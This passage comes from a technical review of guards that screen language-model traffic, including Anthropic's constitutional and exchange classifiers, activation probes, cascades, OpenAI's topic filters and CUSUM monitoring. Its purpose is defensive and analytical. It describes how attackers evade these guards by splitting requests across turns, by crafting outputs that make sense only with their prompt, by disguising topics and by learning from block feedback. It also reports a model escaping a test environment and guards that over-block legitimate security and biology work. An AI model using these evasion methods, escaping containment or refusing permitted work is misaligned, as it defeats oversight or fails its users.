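| Added computation | Not given | 23.7% |

The later version reduced the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It refused about 19 more conversations in a sample of 5,000, an increase of 0.38 percentage points, and the increase was larger on questions about chemistry. When Sharma and colleagues used the improved method with a constitution for all CBRN weapons, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%, so the low refusal rate depended partly on the narrower topic.

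"Constitutional Classifiers" also reports replaying a tenth of the human attackers' prompts against different combinations of defences. The attacks succeeded 16% of the time on a model without refusal training and 14% on the ordinary model. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding both classifiers cut it to 0.5%. The rate was low even without refusal training, probably because attackers had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the guard.

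### Two weaknesses and the exchange classifier

In later tests, Anthropic found two weaknesses in this design. Attackers could get a harmful request past the input classifier by splitting it into parts that looked harmless. They could also make the model produce outputs that made sense only when read with the prompt, because the output classifier didn't process the prompt.

Such attacks tend to make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues measured this for two attacks on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under the other. The large difference between the two worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find methods that weaken the model even less.

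The January 2026 redesign replaced the two classifiers with one exchange classifier, which scores the prompt first and then the prompt together with the response so far. It reuses stored calculations, so each check mainly has to process the new tokens. Cunningham and colleagues trained it exactly like an input classifier.

The researchers compared the exchange classifier with their own reimplementation of the 2025 design, again by paying people to attack both, this time with eight target questions. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's on more than five of the questions. Attackers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the older design and two in 226,000 on the exchange classifier, a reduction of slightly more than half per attempt. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions and took an average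 of 27 hours to find. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find.

The shared context may not explain the whole improvement. The exchange classifier is based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, while the older output classifier used a smaller model, so a more capable model was also checking the responses. Using the larger model made the new system about 50% more expensive to run. The two systems also protected different Claude models, although Cunningham and colleagues don't expect that to have mattered much.

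### How much the prompt should count

Seeing the prompt helped Anthropic's exchange classifier, but in the matched-pair test of LLaDA-Guard and its rivals, some guards flagged the same safe response far more often after an unsafe prompt. These results are consistent if we distinguish between using the prompt to interpret the response and treating the prompt as evidence of harm in its own right.

Bayes' rule separates these roles. One likelihood ratio is for the prompt, and the other is for the response given the prompt. Here are invented ratios of "unsafe" to "safe" for two responses to an alarming prompt:

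| Response | Ratio for the prompt | Ratio for the response without its prompt | Ratio for the response given its prompt | Prompt and response combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but unclear without the prompt | 50 | 1 | 200 | 10,000 |
| Plain refusal | 50 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.05 |

With equal priors, a guard should flag anything with a likelihood ratio above 1. An output-only guard can't decide the first case, because the response alone is equally probable under both labels. Given the prompt, the ratio rises to 200. In the second case, the refusal is such strong evidence of safety that the combined ratio stays well below 1 despite the alarming prompt. An accurate guard would therefore classify both cases correctly, even if it included the prompt's own ratio.

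Real guards make mistakes when they extract too little evidence from the response. Suppose a guard gives the refusal a ratio of 0.5 instead of 0.001. The combined ratio is then 25, so the guard flags the refusal because of the prompt. If the output check leaves out the prompt's ratio, as LLaDA-Guard's does, the score is 0.5 and the refusal passes. The harmful response still scores 200, because the prompt remains in the context.

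The right balance between prompt and response also changes as the response grows. A forecast made after three tokens has to rely on the prompt because there is little other evidence, but by 300 tokens the response should usually determine the verdict.

Training data can teach a classifier not to rely on the prompt alone if the same prompt appears with both harmful and harmless responses, because the prompt then can't predict the label. Sharma and colleagues generated data of this kind, but Cunningham and colleagues added no training specific to exchanges and report no matched-pair test, so it is unclear how often their classifier flags a safe response because of its prompt. Such a mistake does little harm when it replaces the model's own refusal with a stock one, but it matters more when it blocks a safe and useful answer to a question that only sounds dangerous.

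### The cascade

To reduce the cost, Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller exchange classifier in front. It scores all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a second classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, which is about three times as large. Only the second can block anything. The first can therefore raise many false alarms without inconveniencing users, but a harmful exchange that it misses never gets a second check:

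$$P(\text{blocked}) = P(\text{first flags}) \times P(\text{second flags} \mid \text{first flags})$$

If the first stage flags 98% of harmful exchanges and the second flags 95% of those, the cascade blocks about 93%. Improving the second stage could raise this to at most 98%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first stage's threshold low enough to catch the vast majority of their red-teaming examples. At that threshold, about 10% of all traffic went to the second stage.

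The cascade used 5.4 times less computation than the single exchange classifier. A factor of three came from a newer, more efficient second-stage model, and the remaining factor of about 1.8 came from the two-stage arrangement and other changes. The first stage still used about 77% of the system's computation because it processed everything.

Attackers in the bounty programme found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts, nearly the same rate as for the exchange classifier. None of the five produced detailed answers to all eight questions. However, expert attackers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for this system, using automated tools and substantial effort.

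### Reading the guarded model's activations

Because the first stage accounted for most of the cost, the next step was to replace it with something much cheaper. As a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds them up. If $\psi_t$ contains the activations of all layers at token $t$, the probe's logit and its probability of harm are

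$$z_t = W^\top \psi_t + b, \qquad p_t = \sigma(z_t)$$

The guarded model already computes the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, would need about 377,000 operations per token. A separate four-billion-parameter classifier needs about eight billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

A simple probe has two problems. First, a single token with unusual activations can produce a very high score, and in a streaming guard one high score is enough to stop a harmless response. Cunningham and colleagues therefore train the probe on the average logit over the last $M$ tokens:

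$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}$$

The averaging window is $M = 16$ tokens long. If 15 tokens have a logit of −4 and one has a logit of 10, the probability at that one token is 99.995% without smoothing. With smoothing, the average logit is −3.1, which gives a probability of 4%. Harmful text usually produces high logits over many tokens, so it still raises the average, though a little later. Much longer windows performed worse. In use, the probe keeps an exponential moving average instead, which gives recent tokens more weight and requires storing only one number.

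The second problem is that the labels apply to whole exchanges. Suppose two responses share a harmless opening, and only one becomes harmful later. An ordinary loss would push the probe towards a probability of 0.5 throughout the opening. That would be correct for ProbGuard, which forecasts how a response will end, but a probe that decides whether to intervene now should give the opening a low score and raise it only when harm appears.

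Cunningham and colleagues achieve this by weighting the loss at each token:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t=M}^{T} w_t\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'=M}^{T} \exp(\bar z_{t'}/\tau)}$$

The weights add up to 1, and the tokens with the highest scores get most of the weight. A small $\tau$ concentrates the loss on the highest scores, while a very large one makes all tokens count equally. Cunningham and colleagues set $\tau$ to 1.

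Take a response with only three scored positions, whose smoothed logits are −4, −4 and 2. The loss depends on the true label:

| True label | Loss with equal weights | Loss with the softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.72 | 0.15 |
| Harmless | 0.72 | 2.12 |

If the response is harmful, the probe was right to give the opening a low score and the end a high one. Equal weights would penalise it heavily for the opening, but the softmax weights barely do. If the response is harmless, the last score is a false alarm that would have stopped the response, and the softmax weights penalise this error heavily.

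Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers whose data no classifier had trained on. When the probe used both changes and the activations of all layers, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. It did better than the small first-stage classifier and almost as well as the one based on Haiku 4.5. Removing either change or using fewer layers made it worse. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did. The 1.4% figure may also be too low, because the test counted an attack as stopped if the guard flagged it at any point, even after some harmful text had appeared.

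### Combining the two scores

In the final system, the probe monitors every exchange. If its score exceeds a threshold, a Haiku 4.5 classifier also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two logits:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Suppose the probe's logit is 3, a probability of 95%. If the classifier's logit is −1 (27%), the combined logit is 1.2 and the probability is 77%. If the classifier is much more confident that the exchange is harmless, with a logit of −5 (0.7%), the combined logit is −0.6 and the probability falls to 35%. Averaging the two probabilities directly would give 53% in the second case. Logits have no upper or lower limit, so a very confident score shifts the result more than it would in an average of probabilities.

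Combining scores helps most when the two guards make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues checked this by measuring how similarly pairs of guards ranked the jailbreak attempts. The probe and the Haiku 4.5 classifier agreed less with each other than two separate text classifiers did, although all three were trained on the same kind of data. This is probably because the text classifiers build their own representation of the exchange, while the probe uses the guarded model's. Anthropic also argues that an attacker can manipulate a model's output more easily than its internal activations.

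Pairing the probe with the Haiku 4.5 classifier stopped more attacks than pairing two text classifiers, which took more compute to run. Cunningham and colleagues chose each pair's weights on the same data they used to compare the pairs, which makes the results look slightly better than they should. But equal weights worked nearly as well for the probe and classifier, so the exact values of 0.55 and 0.45 probably matter little.

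The classifier runs only when the probe raises an alarm, so the combination can correct the probe's false alarms but not its misses.

### The four systems compared

The final system protects Claude Sonnet 4.5. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no attack that worked on all eight questions. The table compares the final system with the earlier ones, with computation relative to the 2025 design:

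| System | Computation | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 27.8% | 5 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

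The clearest result is that the final system needs about an eighth of the cascade's computation and a fortieth of the exchange classifier's. Anthropic estimates that it would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

The vulnerability rates are harder to compare because the last three are based on only eight vulnerabilities in total. Before testing the last two systems, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward from $25,000 to $35,000 and gave attackers the old questions with their grading lists. These changes probably made attacks easier to develop, so they don't explain the lower rate for the final system.

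The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a December 2025 trial on real traffic. The probe sent about 5.5% of this traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged about one in 110 of those exchanges.

The table suggests a smaller improvement than the 87% drop Anthropic describes, from the original 0.38% to 0.05%. Anthropic's reimplementation of the older design refused 0.073% of traffic, so the final system reduced refusals by about a third. It also refused more than the exchange classifier or the cascade did. An operator who chose it over the cascade would accept 140 more refusals per million requests in exchange for using much less compute.

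These results apply only where the classifiers are running and working correctly. Cunningham and colleagues warn that software bugs can have the same effect as a jailbreak, and some traffic may never reach a guard. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes one such gap, which Anthropic disclosed in a risk report.

Classifiers also need updates as new attacks appear. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in mid-2026 Anthropic added a classifier to Claude Fable 5 that blocks one known jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. That figure is weak evidence of how well the classifier blocks techniques it wasn't built to stop.

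### OpenAI's filter by topic

OpenAI also uses a cascade, but its first stage screens for a topic instead of signs of harm. According to the system card for *ChatGPT agent*, a 2025 product that browses the web and carries out tasks, a fast classifier first detects whether a text is about biology. If it is, a reasoning model determines which category of a biological-threat policy the text belongs to and whether the user may see it. The system checks user messages, calls to external tools and the final output.

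OpenAI tested the tiers separately:

| Tier | Task | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Recognise biology in text resembling real traffic | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Recognise dangerous content in difficult biology examples | 83.8% | 64.7% |

The second test was deliberately hard. It included jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed and borderline cases that biologists had labelled, so the monitor should do better on ordinary traffic.

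Recognising a topic is easier than recognising harm, and the first tier doesn't need retraining whenever the policy changes within that topic, but every harmless biology question goes to the slow second tier. Anthropic's first stage can pass most harmless science without further checks, but it has to detect signs of danger by itself. Either design fails if the first stage doesn't flag a harmful exchange, and an attack could get past a topic filter by disguising the subject.

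OpenAI has since moved closer to Anthropic's approach. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the same two tiers, now for chemistry and cybersecurity as well as biology. Some of the topic classifiers use the guarded model's activations. If any topic classifier flags the text, it goes to the second tier, where a reasoning model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard classifies the particular response.

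For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that detect activation patterns suggesting the model may be about to write something harmful. When one raises an alarm, the system pauses the response while a separate check runs, then either blocks the response or lets it continue. A false alarm at the first step briefly delays the answer instead of blocking it. Because activation patterns differ between models, OpenAI has to retrain these classifiers for each model.

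SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested a version of GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on. It refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio wanted refused and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2% and allowed 99%. These results include the models' own refusals and the requests were about biology, so they can't be compared with Anthropic's refusal rate on general traffic.

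Anthropic has also begun to use the guarded model as a monitor. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes giving Claude a short instruction after each response to assess the safety of the conversation. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the text and can reuse its stored calculations. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. That rate would be far too high for blocking, but the assessment comes after the response and includes a priority score for human review.

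## What guards miss and whom they block by mistake

A guard's detection rate on a test set is measured under favourable conditions. In use, a guard can catch a harmful exchange only if its policy covers the harm, it can process the text, it receives enough of the conversation, and the exchange passes through it at all. If each of these four conditions holds independently for 95% of harmful exchanges, and the guard detects 95% of the exchanges that meet all four, it catches 77% of the total. An attacker who learns which condition is easiest to break can reduce that figure to nearly zero.

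### Harms outside the policy

The Constitutional Classifiers in Anthropic's two papers cover only CBRN weapons. For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic also trained classifiers for cybersecurity and published a list of what they should block:

| Category | Examples | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware development, theft of data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good users |
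| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can also find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, log analysis | Allow |

Fraud without a technical element, captcha solving and theft from cryptocurrency wallets are outside the scope of these classifiers. Separate classifiers cover some of the excluded topics, and Anthropic doesn't consider others harmful. Actual misuse is more varied than any of these lists. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations in seven areas, including influence campaigns, scams and systems for identifying dissidents, all of which a perfect biological-weapons classifier would allow.

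Some of the lines in the table depend on facts that aren't in the exchange. A penetration test and a break-in can involve the same commands and differ only in whether the system's owner agreed. Anthropic wants to block Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find, so the correct label for an exchange can change when a competitor releases a better model. A guard that computes $p(v \mid x, y)$ must give identical exchanges the same score, regardless of who is asking or when.

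### Languages, long inputs, images and tool calls

A guard's error rates apply to the kinds of text it was tested on. The pair-counting perplexity filter wrongly flagged Finnish far more often than English. Lek and colleagues tested LLaDA-Guard only in English. A guard that classifies by meaning should be less sensitive to unfamiliar spelling, but it still needs a threshold that suits each language. Certifying a false-positive rate of 0.05% would take about 6,000 harmless examples per language, or about 102,000 for the 17 languages that PolyGuard covers.

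A document too long for the guard to process at once has to be cut short or split into chunks. Cutting it short leaves some of the text unchecked. Splitting it lets the guard check everything, but each chunk can cause a false alarm. If the false-positive rate is 0.05% per chunk and errors are independent, the guard would flag 4.9% of harmless documents with 100 chunks. Splitting can also separate a request from the context that makes it harmful.

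Agents have the same problem because they often make a long series of tool calls to complete a task. If a guard checks each of 200 calls at that false-positive rate, it interrupts 9.5% of harmless tasks. Checking only the user's request and the final answer avoids those interruptions but misses anything that happens in between, such as an indirect prompt injection in a retrieved email.

A text guard can't score an image unless another model first describes it, and the description may leave out the part that matters. A linear probe could avoid this step if the guarded model accepts images, because that model's activations already reflect the image. The probe would still need training examples that contain images.

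### Adding up evidence over a conversation

An attacker can also spread a harmful request over several turns, each too innocent to trigger the guard. The CUSUM rule, short for cumulative sum, adds up weak evidence across turns. For turn $i$, let $\ell_i$ be the log-likelihood ratio, positive if the turn is more probable in a harmful conversation than in a harmless one. The rule keeps a running total:

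$$G_i = \max(0,\; G_{i-1} + \ell_i), \qquad G_0 = 0$$

It stops the conversation when $G_i$ reaches a limit $h$. Here is an example with invented ratios and a limit of 3:

| Turn | Log-likelihood ratio | Ordinary sum | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.2 | −1.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| 4 | −0.3 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 3.6 |

CUSUM raises an alarm at turn 5. No single turn comes near the limit, and the ordinary sum stays below it because it still includes the negative score from the harmless first turn. Twenty such turns would lower the ordinary sum to −24 but leave CUSUM at zero. An attacker could then send a lot of suspicious text before the ordinary sum reached the limit of 3.

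A theorem by Gary Lorden says that, for a given rate of false alarms, this rule comes close to the shortest possible worst-case delay in detecting a change. The ratios have to be negative on average in harmless conversations and positive once an attack begins. Whether they are depends on how the guard computes them. The log-likelihood ratio of a whole conversation with turns $t_1, \dots, t_n$ is

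$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \frac{p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}, \text{unsafe})}{p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}, \text{safe})}$$

so each turn's ratio should take account of the turns before it. Suppose someone asks four questions whose answers are dangerous only in combination. Scored separately, they might get 0.1, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, and CUSUM would end at 0.3. Given the first three questions, the fourth might score 3.5 instead of 0.1, which would bring the total to 3.7. CUSUM can't recover evidence that the turn-by-turn scores leave out.

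### An audit of six defences

In August 2026, Pratap and colleagues tested six defences on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. They used 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources, along with some of their own, and produced 13,800 records. The prompts were fluent text, such as role-play and hypothetical scenarios. The attackers didn't know which defence was in place and didn't adapt to it, so the defences would probably do worse against a determined attacker.

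Five of the defences check or alter a single prompt:

| Defence | Method | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 13.3% |
| SmoothLLM | Changes random characters in ten copies and takes a majority vote on the results | 15.2% |
| Erase-and-Check | Deletes text from the end of the prompt and filters what remains | 13.2% |
| Self-Denoised Smoothing | Hides 30% of the tokens, has the model fill them in, and takes a vote over seven copies | 10.7% |
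| Semantic Smoothing | Rewrites the prompt in seven ways and takes a vote | 16.0% |
| Perplexity filter | Flags improbable text | 11.5% |

The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of defence. With no defence, four models refused all 100 prompts, while Phi-4 complied with 24 and Granite 4.1 with 56. Erase-and-Check had the same success rate whether it deleted 10% or 50% of the prompt. Its guarantee holds only if the attack is a short string at the end of the prompt, and these prompts had no such string.

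Attacks succeeded more often than against the undefended model in 11 of the 30 combinations of model and defence, and Pratap and colleagues conclude from this that defences can make models less safe. But the defences can't have caused all of these increases. Gemma 4's attack success rate was zero without the perplexity filter and 5% with it, even though the filter flagged nothing and so couldn't have changed the model's answers. Differences of a few points may therefore reflect chance or grading errors.

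The largest increase, from 24% to 38% for Phi-4 with SmoothLLM, has a p-value of about 0.03. One or two such results would be expected by chance among 30 comparisons. Self-Denoised Smoothing's effect on Granite, a drop from 56% to 28%, is too large to be explained by chance.

Llama Guard 3 graded the responses, and three people checked a subset. The Llama Guard models mostly err by failing to flag harmful text, so the true success rates may be somewhat higher.

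The sixth defence was a monitor that applied the CUSUM rule to conversations of four turns, in which the attacker had split a request into harmless-looking parts:

| Model | Success with a single prompt, no defence | Success over four turns | Conversations with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0% | 75.7% | 12.7% |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 56% | 59.9% | 17.6% |
| Phi-4 14B | 24% | 56.1% | 7.3% |
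| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0% | 34.9% | 17.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 21.0% | 26.8% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0% | 5.0% | 0.6% |

Of 6,000 conversations, 2,526 ended in a successful jailbreak, and the monitor raised an alarm in only 306 of these (12.1%). Even if every alarm had come in time to stop the harmful answer, 37% of the 6,000 attacks would still have succeeded. DeepSeek-R1 had refused all single-turn attacks, so its operator would have had no warning from testing it with single prompts.

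The monitor also raised an alarm in 15.1% of the conversations that didn't end in a jailbreak. These conversations appear to be attacks that the model resisted, so the alarms weren't necessarily mistakes, although Pratap and colleagues call 15.1% the false-positive rate. The monitor's false-alarm rate on ordinary users could be quite different. Still, its alarms were no more common when attacks succeeded than when they failed.

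The result doesn't refute CUSUM or the monitoring method that Pratap and colleagues set out to test. The original work on that method reported a 93% success rate on its own benchmark. It didn't specify how to add up the evidence, so Pratap and colleagues chose CUSUM. They fed it scores from individual turns, which stayed in the harmless range because each turn was harmless by itself. Half of these scores came from a keyword search and half from a language model. The 12.1% is therefore an average over two monitors, and one may have done much better than the other.

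### Traffic that never reaches the guard

A guard can also miss harmful exchanges because someone has switched it off. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) discloses that the company's classifiers against biological weapons didn't run on any traffic through its human-feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. Constantin reports that the gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

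The cause was a setting, meant only for internal use, that switched off both blocking and logging, so no flagged exchange reached a reviewer. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, often without screening that could stop even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic plans for. The vast majority of contractors could hold open-ended conversations. Anthropic wrote that, before April 2026, an attacker could probably have gained access by getting hired.

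Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent during this period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from other red-teaming, and 62 came from neither. These numbers suggest little misuse, though Sonnet 5 may have failed to recognise some dangerous messages.

The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees with Anthropic that the error is worrying mainly because it suggests there may be other, undiscovered gaps. This gap affected a large amount of traffic for nearly a year at a company that had invested heavily in its classifiers. Red-teaming didn't reveal it, since red-teamers normally attack a guard through the channels where it is running. An operator can look for such gaps by taking harmless test phrases that the guard always flags, sending them through every route to the model, and checking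 that each one raises an alarm.

### Reviewing conversations afterwards

A review after the response can catch some of what a live guard misses, because it has more time and can use the whole conversation. Since June 2026, Anthropic has used self-assessment, in which Claude judges each conversation after responding. Claude gives the conversation a priority score for human review, states what kind of harm it involves and whether Claude refused, and adds a one-sentence reason.

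Zhang and colleagues measured their 78% detection rate against a stronger classifier's verdicts, so it doesn't count harm that the stronger classifier missed. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), the assessment takes about ten tokens and adds less than 2% to the computation. The report also describes a test of four model sizes at a false-positive rate of 1%, in which the smallest model caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%.

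The method also generalises to harms outside its training data. When Anthropic removed all examples of fraud, the model still caught at least 80% of fraud. This is useful because people find new kinds of misuse faster than developers can write policies for them. In one case, self-assessment found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer, which Anthropic reported to the US clearing house for such cases. In another, it helped Anthropic find a group using Claude to automate romance scams.

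Self-assessment works poorly as a live filter. It reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, according to 凤凰网, because attackers can see which messages it blocks and try other wordings. Running it in the background gives them no such feedback, but the review then comes after the user has received the answer. It can therefore end a scam that needs thousands of messages but can't stop someone from getting a single dangerous answer.

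The model learned to assess conversations from a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, so it probably misses the same things. A model that deceived its users could also lie in its assessment.

### Misuse spread over many requests

Each night, Anthropic groups the flags by organisation and sends accounts with repeated high-priority flags to its safety team. Grouping helps because false alarms rarely cluster by chance. With a 1% false-positive rate and independent errors, an account with ten harmless conversations a day has about a 1 in 9,000 chance of getting three or more flags that day. A company with 10,000 harmless conversations should expect about 100 false flags, so the number of flags has to be judged against the volume of traffic. In practice, errors aren't independent, and a security team that asks similar questions all day may trigger the same false alarm each time.

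This kind of analysis needs a record of past requests, which many companies don't want a supplier to keep. Under a zero data retention agreement, a provider discards prompts and responses after checking them. In June 2026, Anthropic introduced a retention rule for its most capable models that also applied to organisations with such agreements. According to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, Anthropic argued that it needed the data to find sophisticated misuse spread across multiple requests. Banks, healthcare providers and law firms replied that privacy rules prevented them from using the models on those terms.

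Anthropic's answer is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which entered public beta in November 2026 (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*). Customers keep the activity data in their own cloud storage under their own encryption keys, and automated systems search it for misuse. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, alerts go to the customer and nobody at Anthropic reads them.

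This arrangement suits a bank that wants to catch a rogue employee or someone using a stolen password, provided the bank has staff to read the alerts. It offers much less protection if the customer is the attacker, because the alerts then go to the attacker. The scheme therefore relies on Anthropic's choice of which organisations may join.

### What false alarms cost legitimate users

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this the safety margin. In the likelihood-ratio test, this means lowering the threshold $\eta$, which causes more false alarms but fewer misses. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the margin for Fable 5 was much larger than for any earlier model.

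When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, a less capable Claude model usually answers instead. Anthropic's early data, cited by Tech Jacks Solutions, showed such fallbacks in fewer than 5% of sessions. That 5% ceiling is much higher than the 0.05% refusal rate in the December 2025 trial of Constitutional Classifiers, but a session can contain many requests, and Fable 5's classifiers cover more subjects.

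An average also doesn't show which users are affected. If 4% of sessions trigger a fallback, and all of them are among the 5% that involve security work, security workers would lose access to the better model in 80% of those sessions.

At launch, Fable 5's classifiers blocked almost all biology queries. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to define the permitted uses in more detail, then retrained the classifier. Biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful requests, but gives no figure for how many it missed. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, which ruled out most professional drug research.

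Anthropic made Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers stricter after launch. Amazon researchers had found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, but it still trained a new classifier to block the technique. This classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, even though an attacker could use another model to find the same vulnerabilities.

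David Bianco, a security researcher at Cisco, thinks that such blocks now favour attackers. In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026) describes how an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and compromised the AI company Hugging Face. When Hugging Face asked its usual cloud model to help investigate, the model refused. Switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, delayed the company's response, and few companies could have made that switch during an emergency. Bianco doesn't say whether a guard or the model's own training caused the refusal, which matters because an operator can adjust a guard much more easily.

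In his view, attackers choose a model that doesn't refuse. Test results in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) partly support him. On 1,849 prompts that asked for help with cyber misuse, the leading open-weight model gave a forbidden answer 44% of the time, compared with less than 16% for every closed frontier model. The paper also notes that most people who ask a model for security help are defenders.

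The argument is strongest for tasks that open-weight models do well and much weaker for tasks where the best closed models are clearly ahead, because blocking the latter denies attackers help they can't get elsewhere. Anthropic's rule on finding vulnerabilities sets roughly the right limit, but the safety margin extends the block well beyond it.

Hidden blocks cause a further problem because legitimate users don't know to rephrase the request or switch to another model. Fable 5 launched with safeguards against its use in developing frontier language models, and users couldn't see when these applied. After AI researchers complained, the company made the safeguards visible and told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff". However, visible blocks also give attackers feedback that they wouldn't get from background review.

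### Exemptions for verified users

Verifying users gives the guard some information missing from the text. Suppose an exchange is 100 times as probable under "unsafe" as under "safe". If one in 100 people who send such requests is malicious, the probability of harm is about 50%. If the share among verified users is one in 10,000, the probability falls to about 1%. An operator can therefore use a higher threshold for verified users without changing the classifier.

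Companies have set up several schemes of this kind:

- Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes exempting manually vetted users from the output classifiers.
- Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives biologists access to several Claude models with more permissive safeguards.
- OpenAI gives selected life-science institutions more detailed answers on dual-use topics, after considering their biosafety and security controls and what they plan to do.
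- Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, is available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work.

These schemes suit large institutions better than independent researchers or small firms, which may lack the paperwork or the contract. Applying also takes time, so a company that first needs an exemption during a break-in will probably get it too late.

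A narrower exemption can specify the task as well as the user. In self-assessment, an administrator can add a note that a team may look for flaws in one open-source system. Claude then stops flagging work on that system but still flags attacks on other systems. This limits the damage if someone steals an exempted account.

If a verified user has a broad exemption, anyone who steals that user's access can do everything the user could. This can happen even at a company that designs such controls. In another incident from Anthropic's risk report, as summarised by thezvi, a small number of contractors used an exploit to obtain a key for Claude Mythos Preview, which let them hold unrestricted conversations with it.

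## How guards hold up when attackers adapt to them

Most published detection rates come from fixed sets of jailbreaks. These rates overstate how well a guard resists a determined attacker, who can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting past a guard, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting past it at least once. An attacker who learns from each failure should do better.

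Developers also train on the attacks that researchers publish. A guard that blocks a well-known jailbreak may have learned only its wording, and the guarded model may also have learned to refuse it. Cunningham and colleagues warn that developers who rely only on synthetic benchmarks can overfit to a limited set of cases, and recommend regular tests by human attackers. Backtranslation, for example, stopped 94% of the attacks prepared against an unguarded model, but only 56% when the attacker could query the guarded system.

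Tests with known techniques are still common. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index of how well models refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones. The index uses common adversarial techniques and leaves more sophisticated ones to later versions. It tests closed models through their developers' own services, where guards may be running, and open-weight models without any safety classifiers. The index can therefore help a buyer compare services, but it doesn't show how much a guard adds or how long the guard would withstand an attacker who studied it.

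### What an attacker can learn from the guard

How well an attacker can adapt depends on what the guard reveals:

| Access to the guard | What the attacker learns | Where this happens |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing before the real attempt | Tests with fixed prompts |
| Block-or-pass replies | Whether each attempt got through | Public chat services and most bounty programmes |
| Scores | How close each blocked attempt came to passing | Moderation services that return probabilities |
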